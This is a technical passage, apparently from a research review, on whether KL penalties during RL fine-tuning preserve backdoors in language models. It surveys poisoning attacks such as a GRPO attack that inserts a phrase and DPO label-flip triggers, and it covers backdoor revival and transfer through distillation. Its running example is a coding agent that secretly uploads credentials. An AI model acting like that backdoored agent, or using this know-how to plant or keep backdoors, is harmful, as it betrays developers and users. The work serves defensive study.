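The ASR can also miss a backdoor because it counts only one malicious action. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took agents with one backdoor and fine-tuned them to add a second, with a different trigger and action. This eliminated about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other agents, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action, which a test for only the original action would have missed.

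The researchers then trained the agents to behave normally when the second trigger was present, which also stopped nearly all the remaining original backdoors. One agent now responded harmlessly to the original trigger, but its intermediate layers still favoured words connected with recognising that trigger. This suggests that removal was incomplete, though it doesn't show whether the harmful action could return.

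Changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can also stop a backdoor temporarily without retraining. *Representational Inertia* (2026) inserted activations from an original model into a backdoored model with 1.1 billion parameters. The backdoor still worked almost every time when the insertions were made in roughly the first half of the layers, but it stopped working when they were made about three quarters of the way through the model. It would presumably work again as soon as the insertions ended.

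A paired test of the KL penalty therefore needs to give both copies, one trained with the penalty and one without, the same short SFT on harmless data and then measure the ASR again. Suppose the ASR falls to 10 per cent in the copy trained without the penalty and stays at 90 in the other, but is 90 in both after the extra SFT. The penalty would then have prevented only the suppression of the backdoor, and dropping it would have protected a developer only until the next round of fine-tuning.

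A KL penalty could also help the developer if pirate SFT has already suppressed the backdoor in the reference model. Applied on ordinary prompts, the penalty discourages the model from returning to normal speech. That return revived the backdoors in the Llama models, so the penalty would probably help keep them suppressed.

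## Experiments that switch the KL penalty off or change its strength

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts one backdoored model through the same reinforcement learning at several values of β, which would settle the question. Zhan and colleagues trained at β = 0.001, Lai and colleagues at 0.04, and Syros and colleagues at zero. Their models, triggers and rewards differ so much that comparing the three results reveals little about the effect of β.

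Some researchers have varied β and measured how much a model forgets of its ordinary skills, or how many of its parameters change, rather than whether a backdoor survives. Others have varied it when training a clean model on poisoned data, to test whether the penalty stops the model from learning bad behaviour.

### Forgetting with and without the penalty

The closest substitute is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation with a given result. They measured how many points of accuracy each model gained on its own task and lost, on average, on the others, which also included mathematics problems and two tests of safe behaviour. Triggered prompts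 in a backdoor experiment would correspond to these other tasks, because training samples neither.

GRPO without a KL penalty had about the same gains and losses as GRPO with β = 0.05 for every model and task, except Llama models trained on instruction following. The table compares SFT with penalised GRPO for the two larger models. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tasks.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
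|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The penalty therefore can't be the main reason that GRPO forgets less than SFT. It is less clear what a penalty would do in a run that causes real damage, because GRPO caused almost none in five of these six cases. The exception was Llama 8B on instruction following, the task on which the penalty made a difference to the Llama models. This is consistent with the penalty having more effect when GRPO does more damage.

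The training setups for SFT and GRPO were also more alike here than those for the two stages in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the learning rates differed by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate for each model, apparently for both methods, and by default each run made two passes through the data. A low learning rate therefore can't explain why GRPO forgot so little.

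They attribute this to on-policy sampling. GRPO differs from SFT in its KL penalty, how it weights responses and where the responses come from, and they tested each difference. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison within groups, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. The worst case was again Llama 8B on instruction following, which lost 7.7 points. They then tried SFT on correct answers that the model had generated itself before training began, which still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, without a KL penalty or reinforcement learning.

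A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why this helps. They represented a model's responses as a curve, trained it to cover a new hump, and measured how much of an old hump was lost. When the model could form only one hump, on-policy training lost slightly more of the old hump than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model could form two, SFT shifted probability from the old hump to the new target, losing 0.12 of the old one, while on-policy training moved the second hump and left the old one largely intact. On-policy training also began to erode the old hump when the new target was far from anything the model already produced.

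A backdoor resembles the case with two humps, because the attacker has trained the model to keep its triggered and ordinary behaviour apart. If the resemblance holds, reinforcement learning on ordinary prompts would leave the backdoor intact at any β, and so would SFT on the model's own fresh answers. The SFT prediction would be easy to test, and the test would separate the effect of on-policy sampling from the other differences between Zhan and colleagues' two stages.

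### Longer training, where the penalty does preserve something

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found a clearer effect of the penalty. They looked for forgetting on the same kind of problem the model was training on, and measured the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming without a penalty, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 32.2 to 63.0 per cent, but the share it could solve within 64 attempts fell from 84.8 to 70.3 per cent.

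They then added a KL penalty at β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On mathematics, both strengths limited what the models learned, and the models still forgot more than they did with replay, in which the model keeps retraining on its own earlier successes. On programming, the stronger penalty preserved most of what the initial model could solve in 64 attempts but sharply reduced the improvement from training.

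So a KL coefficient of 0.01, a quarter of the common 0.04, can preserve behaviour that training would otherwise remove. Shen and colleagues point out that the penalty protects only what the reference model can already do, which is why it helped less with skills learned during the run. A backdoor in the reference model is the kind of behaviour it protects. Of these substitutes, the programming result most supports the suspicion that a KL penalty preserves backdoors.

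But this supports only direct preservation. The test problems resembled the training problems, so the penalty acted on the measured behaviour or something very close to it. Training was also making that behaviour less likely by making other answers to the same problems more likely. Neither is true of a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training. The penalised model also learned much less, so an unpenalised run stopped at the same level of improvement might have kept as much of the behaviour, as happened in the toy case with one shared parameter.

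The two studies probably disagree because their runs and measures differ. Chen and colleagues trained on instructions for about 200 updates, if their batch size of 128 counts prompts, whereas Shen and colleagues trained on logic puzzles for thousands of gradient steps. Counting problems solved at least once in 64 attempts also reveals the loss of rare answers, which ordinary accuracy on other tasks would not show.

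On-policy sampling looks less protective in the longer runs too. Shen and colleagues collected the successful responses from a reinforcement learning run and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, once in their original order and once shuffled. Averaged over problems, a 3B Llama model ended 12.4 points below its best programming performance with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled one. Neither run had a KL penalty. A model's samples shift with what it has recently learned, and this drift can make it lose answers that it has stopped producing. The loss occurs on prompts in the training set and similar ones, so again it need not affect a backdoor whose trigger is absent from them.

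The penalty also worked less well than keeping updates small. On mathematics, training without the penalty collapsed at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, and adding the penalty did not reliably prevent this.

Even very small coefficients can matter when training samples the relevant prompts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward to discourage false statements. At β = 0.001, the model learned to give very short answers, which contained few errors but did worse on a general test of chat quality. At β = 0.003, its answers stayed informative. This may be because the divergence adds up over all the tokens in a response, so changing the style throughout a long answer incurs a much larger penalty than changing one command. Zhan and colleagues' β = 0.001 may have had little effect, but more because the trigger almost never appeared in training and the run was short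 than because the coefficient was small.

### Preserving only correct answers

Developers can also narrow the penalty instead of weakening it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward divergence for one prompt into three parts. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model gives a correct response, and $q_\theta$ the same probability for the model in training. A plus sign marks a model's distribution over correct responses only, and a minus sign its distribution over incorrect ones:

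$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\theta)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^-_\theta)$$

The first part pulls the model back toward the reference model's success rate, and the last pulls it toward the reference model's particular mistakes. The proposed method penalises only divergence from the reference model among correct responses. At its optimum, the model always answers correctly and gives correct answers in the same proportions relative to each other as the reference model does.

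Whether this would protect a developer from a backdoor depends on the checker. If the checker marks an upload of credentials as a failure, the narrowed penalty does not pull the model toward uploading them. But a test that checks only the bug fix also passes an agent that uploads the credentials and then fixes the bug, so the method would preserve the backdoor as a legitimate way of solving the task. If 99 per cent of the reference model's correct responses to a triggered prompt include the upload, so will 99 per cent of the responses at the new optimum.

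### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues' main claim is that on-policy training stays near the initial model by itself, in which case removing the KL penalty should change little. They used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning, and trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with hardly any decline in older skills, while SFT caused much more forgetting for the same improvement.

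Their argument is easiest to follow when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model samples many responses to a prompt, discards those with reward 0 and learns to reproduce the rest. Its new distribution is the old one restricted to successful responses and rescaled. Of all distributions that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the old distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on what the model can represent, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point.

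Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, the coding agent fixes the bug and uploads the credentials 60 per cent of the time, fixes the bug without uploading them 1 per cent of the time, and fails to fix it the other 39 per cent. If the reward depends only on the fix, discarding the failures leaves 98.4 per cent uploads and 1.6 per cent clean fixes, so the odds of an upload against a clean fix are still 60 to 1. As the penalty coefficient β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy under the KL penalty approaches this same distribution.

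With no penalty, every mixture of equally rewarded behaviours is optimal, so the objective alone doesn't determine which one the model ends up with. Shenfeld and colleagues' result suggests that on-policy training leads to the same mixture as a tiny penalty would. Real gradient steps can lead to a different mixture. In a model with one free parameter per response, for instance, the more common of two rewarded responses becomes even more common relative to the other, so the share of uploads would rise further. Setting β to zero doesn't help to remove the backdoor in either case.

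Several experiments support the explanation. A simpler on-policy method that learned only from successes behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad responses written by other models behaved like SFT. In a small image-classification task, the researchers could calculate which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the initial model's predictions, and SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. This result leaves some room for indirect preservation, since it means that unpenalised reinforcement learning does not stay as close to the initial model as it could, and that staying closer retains more.

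Chen and colleagues found a looser link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their runs. Their 1B Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 from its initial version after GRPO on Countdown, yet it lost nothing on other tasks. Their 1.5B Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, but it lost 14 points. Divergences on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, partly because responses differ in length. Even so, keeping divergence low with a penalty doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour survives, and a behaviour can survive even when divergence is high.

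### How many parameters change

Another way to measure update size is to count the parameters that training leaves unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of parameters unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for SFT.

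The KL penalty had little effect on how many parameters changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO. With the penalty, 69.8 per cent of parameters were unchanged, compared with 68.8 per cent without it. Results from released models are consistent with this. Three methods without a KL term left between 76.9 and 86.5 per cent of parameters unchanged, while DPO, whose loss contains the reference model, left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the training data were unlike the model's own output. SFT on answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2 per cent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that most parameters stay unchanged mainly because the model is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' account of forgetting.

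The parameters that reinforcement learning changes lie in nearly every weight matrix of the model, so there is no obvious place where training couldn't affect a backdoor. The measurements therefore don't support the idea that a backdoor survives because it sits in the unchanged parameters.

The count also depends on numerical precision. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training in bfloat16 with the same training in the more precise float32 format. The two resulting models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared in float32. In bfloat16, many of the "unchanged" parameters had been receiving updates too small for the format to record.

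The same rounding would affect Zhan and colleagues' GRPO stage if they stored its result in bfloat16. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Each Adam step usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate. At a peak rate of 0.0000005, 150 steps could move it by at most about 0.000075, and only if every step went in the same direction. Most weights of that size would therefore round back to their old values at any β. The share of unchanged weights is best read as a rough measure of update size, and it can't show that the penalty, or sparsity itself, protected anything.

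### A clean reference model and poisoned training data

In the reverse case, the reference model is clean and the bad behaviour comes from the training data. The penalty pulls toward the clean behaviour, and training does sample the prompts that elicit the bad behaviour. This tests how well a penalty can hold a model to its reference when training pushes hard the other way.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied GRPO training spread over several computers that share their responses. In one experiment, all participants answered the same school mathematics problems, and one participant in four was an attacker. The attacker sent correct solutions that began with the phrase "All hail to the thief". The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so these solutions received full reward, and the honest participants trained on them as if their own models had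 written them. Without a KL penalty, nearly all of the honest models' solutions contained the phrase after about 40 updates.

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attack with the KL penalty set to β = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The penalty gave minimal protection, and it harmed learning when there was no attacker.

A rough calculation shows why the KL penalty doesn't keep the honest models from learning the attacker's phrase. The honest participants started from a 1.5B Qwen base model that at first struggled with the problems. Suppose that in a group of 12 responses, only the attacker's three earn any reward. Each of the three then has an advantage of +1.73, which multiplies the push toward every token of the solution, including the phrase. If the program put the $K_3$ estimator in the loss, as the original GRPO did, the penalty's push against a token that the model overuses has a strength of β times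 $1-e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the log-ratio of the model's probability for the token to the reference's. Because $1-e^{-s}$ is always below 1, the push toward the phrase is at least 17 times as strong as the push against it at β = 0.1, and at least 173 times as strong at β = 0.01. The push toward the phrase weakens once the honest models solve most problems and the advantages shrink, but by then they have learned the phrase.

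In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a backdoor trained in with DPO was stronger at lower β. They took a public dataset of response pairs on harmlessness and, in 4 or 5 per cent of the pairs, added a trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the worse response became the preferred one. A 7B Llama model trained on this data gave more harmful responses when the trigger was present. The researchers attribute the effect of β to the model being freer to move away from the reference when β is low.

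The DPO loss makes this more precise. For one pair it is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is how far the model has shifted its preference toward the chosen response, in log-odds relative to the reference model. Suppose that training has mostly fitted a pair once $\sigma(\beta h)$ reaches 0.9. That requires

$$h=\frac{\ln 9}{\beta}\approx\frac{2.2}{\beta}$$

The preference has to shift by 4.4 at β = 0.5 and by 22 at β = 0.1, so a poisoned label moves the model much further toward the harmful response when β is small. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which would slow learning at low β, but this factor largely cancels because Pathmanathan and colleagues used an optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent size.

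The different role of β probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two studies. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term that a large enough advantage outweighs. In DPO, β sets how far the model must move to satisfy each label, so there is no separate term to outweigh it. The GRPO attack was also stronger. Blagoev and colleagues' attacker supplied 25% of all responses, and these earned full reward, while the poisoned pairs made up at most 5% of the DPO data. The GRPO attack soon affected nearly every response, so a moderate effect of β would be hard to see, whereas the DPO study used a graded score of harmfulness. Only the DPO study used a trigger, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since in both studies the penalty acted on the prompts that taught the bad behaviour.

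A method for SFT gives a result closer to the DPO one. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) found that a larger β made models safer after training on data with hidden harmful examples, but slightly worse at school mathematics. But the method contrasts two reference models, so its β isn't the strength of a plain KL penalty.

A KL penalty of 0.1 would be as weak at keeping a backdoor in place as it was at keeping one out only if training pushed as hard against the backdoor as the attacker's training pushed for it. Blagoev and colleagues' attacker showed the model examples of the new behaviour at every update. A developer who relies on on-policy sampling has to wait for the backdoored model to behave well on a triggered prompt by itself, which rarely happens when the backdoor is strong.

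### How well forgetting stands in for losing a backdoor

Chen and colleagues' comparison of β = 0.05 with β = 0 is a fair test of indirect preservation, with an ordinary skill in place of the backdoor. Both a skill and a backdoor are in the model before reinforcement learning begins, and the training prompts and the reward may not involve either one. In that case, training can damage them only through shared parameters.

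Ordinary forgetting and backdoor removal don't always go together, though. SFT lowered the scores of Chen and colleagues' 8B Llama model on other tasks by between 28 and 39 points, while the backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted in a web-browsing agent still worked every time after clean SFT. One reason may be how firmly the attacker has trained the behaviour. If training lowers the log-odds of a response by 1, a model that gave a correct answer 55 per cent of the time will give it 31 per cent of the time. After the same drop, a backdoor with odds of 13,000 to 1, like the weakest of the three that Zhan and colleagues measured before SFT, will still work more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If β makes little difference to ordinary forgetting, it should make even less difference to the ASR of a backdoor this strong.

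That reasoning doesn't cover a backdoor that earlier training has weakened. Zhan and colleagues' 7B model had an ASR of 20 per cent after SFT, and the same change in log-odds would reduce it to 8 per cent. Such a backdoor might be more fragile than an ordinary skill. Pretraining supports a skill like arithmetic with examples from many contexts, whereas Zhan and colleagues' backdoor came from 2,345 pairs of examples about one comment and one command.

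Averages can also hide the loss of a single behaviour, since an average loss of 0.2 points across several tasks could combine a large fall on one with small gains on the rest. The two safety tests in Chen and colleagues' set are probably the best guide to a backdoor, because refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones is also a learned behaviour that depends on a feature of the prompt. Chen and colleagues included these tests because fine-tuning often erodes safe behaviour. Comparing values of β on those tests alone would be more informative than comparing them on the average.

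A lower score after an unpenalised run, whether it measures an ability or a backdoor, might mean only that the behaviour has become harder to elicit. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining brought back abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten, much as suppressed backdoors returned in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

The most direct way to improve this evidence would be to plant a backdoor in the Llama models and repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison on instruction following, the only task where they found that the penalty mattered.

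## Whether matching a backdoored model on ordinary prompts carries the backdoor across

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. With a KL penalty, the reference model is the teacher and the model in training is the student.

Distillation experiments test for a stronger effect than indirect preservation, which only limits the damage to a backdoor. If a student with no backdoor can acquire one by matching a backdoored teacher on ordinary prompts, then a KL penalty could rebuild a damaged backdoor even if training never samples the trigger.

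### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, they instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists then names the owl as its favourite animal more often. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model.

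In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether meaningful associations between numbers and animals carried the preference. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If those associations carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental features of the weights, which are useful to a student only if it has them too. A model that starts training from its reference model shares all of these features.

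### The theorem and its conditions

According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), a theorem on subliminal learning shows that a student that starts close enough to the teacher will acquire the teacher's trait, but the proof covers only a single step of gradient descent. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar guarantee for networks whose task outputs and distilled outputs share all but the last layer.

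The argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let $g$ be the gradient there of a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait in one small step, to $\theta_T=\theta_0-\eta_T g$. The student then tries to match the teacher on ordinary inputs. Near $\theta_0$, its mismatch is about

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_T)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_T)$$

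where $F$, as before, weights each parameter change by its effect on ordinary outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by $-\eta\,\eta_T F g$, so its trait loss changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trait}}\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,g^{\top}Fg\;\le\;0$$

The quantity $g^{\top}Fg$ is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. So to first order, the student either moves toward the trait or stays where it is. It stays only if the step that gave the teacher the trait had no first-order effect on ordinary outputs.

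A run with a KL penalty meets some of these conditions better than others.

| | In the theorem | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the student starts | at the weights the teacher started from | at the teacher itself |
| What separates the two models | the step that gave the teacher its trait | whatever training has changed so far |
| Length of training | one step | usually hundreds of steps |
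| Update rule | plain gradient descent | usually Adam |

The first condition is more than satisfied, although this also means that the penalty's gradient is zero at the start. The second is harder to meet. If $\delta$ is the movement away from the reference model, one gradient step on the penalty changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\beta\,G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}F\delta$. This step is guaranteed to strengthen the backdoor when $\delta$ points along $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$, the direction that weakens the backdoor fastest. There is no reason to expect reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to move the model in that direction.

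When training moves the parameters in another direction, the penalty can do the opposite. For example, let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}=(1,1)$ and $\delta=(2,-1)$. Training has weakened the backdoor, since $G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}\delta=1$. Suppose ordinary outputs are nine times as sensitive to the second parameter as to the first, as measured by $F=\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$. Then $G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}F\delta=2-9=-7$, so the penalty weakens the backdoor further while moving ordinary outputs back toward the reference model's.

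A developer could, however, meet the theorem's condition by accident. Suppose they discover the backdoor, take a small gradient step against it, and then run reinforcement learning with the original model as the reference. The penalty would then begin to undo the repair, even if none of the training prompts contained the trigger. Using the repaired model as the reference avoids this.

### Many steps and a different optimizer

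Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect outlasts the first step. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs unrelated to the digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. After about 300 steps, it classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

The matching gradient pointed slightly toward better digit classification on 78 per cent of the steps. It was almost unrelated to the classification gradient, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it usually keeps the same sign over many steps.

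Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that training language models with Adam transferred animal preferences but training with plain gradient descent did not, although both reached a similarly low training loss. They trace this to a small number of parameters with very large gradients, which dominate the updates in plain gradient descent. Adam scales the update for each parameter separately, so a small but consistent signal in the others can build up. The finding is not settled. Blank and colleagues mention concurrent work in which plain gradient descent succeeded after tuning, though they could not replicate that result. In the original experiments on small networks, a single step of plain gradient descent was enough for transfer.

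If the finding holds, the theorem covers the optimizer that barely produces the effect in language models. It doesn't cover Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately and can therefore change the sign of the result. Developers normally use Adam for reinforcement learning, so transfer is possible in that setting but not guaranteed.

Blank and colleagues also found that the preferences didn't transfer in any of the three models they tried when they trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA. A KL penalty in full-parameter training would therefore transfer such traits poorly.

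### A backdoor that crossed through lists of numbers

Most work on subliminal learning concerns simple preferences, but a backdoor also requires the student to learn when to show the behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that students can learn this. The teachers, trained from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers continued lists of numbers, and the researchers kept about 90,000 continuations that best distinguished each teacher from the original model. They then trained copies of the original model, as students, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

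The data contained no names and no French, but the students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no names. The rate was 20.2 per cent for names that weren't in the teachers' training data either. The teachers' rate was 95.5 per cent. Individual students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent.

So matching a backdoored model on ordinary prompts can carry a backdoor across with no coverage, but the result depended heavily on the setup. Both teacher and student used a LoRA restricted to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When the researchers extended a LoRA of the same rank to the other layers, the students answered in French at most 1.0 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that transfer weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows, which agrees with what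 Blank and colleagues found.

The training was also far longer than a typical reinforcement learning stage. It took about 45,000 updates (16 passes through 90,000 examples in batches of 32), and matching the teacher was the only objective. Zhan and colleagues' GRPO stage took 150 updates at a peak learning rate 200 times lower, with the KL penalty multiplied by 0.001. Learning rates for LoRA and full training aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large makes the same transfer unlikely in a run like theirs.

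### Backdoors that fail to cross, and the role of coverage

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six backdoored Llama 2 models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model by training it to match the backdoored model's full output probabilities on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions.

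| Trigger | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| The phrase "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| The word "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Every student's ASR stayed below 6 per cent, and in three of the six the trigger made the behaviour no more common. Even the backdoor with an ASR of 93.3 per cent in the teacher didn't transfer, so the weak teachers, most of which had an ASR of around 20 per cent, don't fully explain the result.

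De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to how rarely the triggers occur in Alpaca. They found that backdoors did transfer when their triggers overlapped with wording common in clean data. In one test, the backdoor made the model answer in French, and a Llama 2 student did so on 62.8 per cent of triggered prompts and 1.9 per cent of others. The complete trigger was still rare in the data, but parts of it were common. When the researchers removed every example containing any part of the trigger and then gradually put them back, transfer increased as more were restored.

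Shared weights can't explain this result, because a Mistral student, from a different developer's model family, acquired the French backdoor from a Llama 2 teacher at 68.6 per cent, slightly more than the Llama 2 student. Transfer here depends on whether the training prompts include triggered prompts or ones that resemble them. On prompts with part of the trigger, the teacher still writes normal answers but gives the backdoor response a somewhat higher probability, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns to do the same.

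A KL penalty also compares probabilities, so on such prompts it could directly preserve a backdoor even if the training logs contained only normal answers. A developer who searched those logs for bad behaviour would wrongly conclude that the training prompts did not cover the trigger.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), four backdoors with artificial triggers worked on 96 to 100 per cent of triggered images in the teachers, but on less than 1 per cent in students distilled on clean images. Backdoors tied to patterns that occur naturally in clean images still worked 95 to 99 per cent of the time in the students. The students were smaller than their teachers, so they couldn't have shared all of the teachers' weights.

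Lee and colleagues also distilled students on only 50 of the dataset's classes. The attack success rate was at least 94 per cent when those classes included the one the backdoor makes the model predict, and zero when they didn't. To inherit the backdoor, a student may need exposure to its output as well as to something like its trigger, though a student that never trains on a class may also be unlikely to predict it for any reason.

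### Sampled text and full probabilities

Distillation can train a student on the text a teacher writes or on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same data. The teachers, one Qwen and one Gemma model, refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Each teacher had two students, one of the same size and one smaller. Training used either 3,000 lists of numbers or 3,000 answers to general questions, and updated all of the students' parameters.

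The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the students refused, averaged over the four students. The row for five-digit numbers combines two triggers.

| Trigger | Before distillation | Number lists, text only | Number lists, probabilities | Answers, text only | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | 1.8% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 21.5% |
| A five-digit number | 3.1% | 2.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 22.6% |
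| Words common in the answers | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Across all triggers and both datasets, students trained on text refused 1.72 per cent of triggered prompts, down from 2.19 per cent before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47 per cent on average. The highest rate was 85.5 per cent, for a Gemma student with the trigger that overlapped with its training data.

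The first row matters most for indirect preservation. Its trigger is a made-up word that essentially never appears in either dataset, but students that matched probabilities still partly acquired the backdoor. This conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' results, in which students also matched probabilities but acquired almost none of the backdoor when triggers were rare. The difference may be due to the behaviours the backdoors trigger. A chat model already refuses some requests, so a slight shift can produce more refusals, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against its safety training. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the individual figures are uncertain.

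Their students refused in their own words, and none produced the exact refusal sentence that the teachers had learned. By a standard as strict as Zhan and colleagues', every student would have had an attack success rate of zero. A student can apparently learn a general tendency more easily than a precise action, and a credential-stealing backdoor needs the precise action. But a model that already has the backdoor doesn't need to learn the attacker's address.

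Training on sampled text differs from matching probabilities mainly in how much data the student needs. On average, both give the same gradient, because the teacher writes likely tokens more often. But a single sample gives very little information about a small difference in probability. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on sampled lists alone, using a somewhat different teacher and 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as in their main experiment. The student first answered prompts with female names in French after about 3.4 million examples. It did so on 17.0 per cent of such prompts at its best checkpoint and 8.5 per cent at its last.

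A KL penalty usually compares probabilities only for the tokens that the trained model samples, which provides less information than the full distribution but more than the text alone. When the two models give a token similar probabilities, this comparison adds almost no signal or noise, whereas training on text still pushes the student toward that token. Results for students that match probabilities are therefore probably a better guide to the penalty than results for students trained on text.

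### A penalty that protects behaviour it never samples

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also used a KL penalty to prevent subliminal learning. They fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on data from teachers instructed to prefer particular animals. The penalty, calculated only on the training prompts, discouraged divergence from the original model, which had no such instruction. Its weight was 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then declined to zero.

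The researchers measured the probability that a model names the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite, a question that never appeared in training. After training on number lists, this probability rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. After training on solutions to school mathematics problems, it rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 points with it. The models improved at mathematics by nearly the same amount in both cases, 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, although the penalty reduced Llama 3 8B's improvement by 7.3 points.

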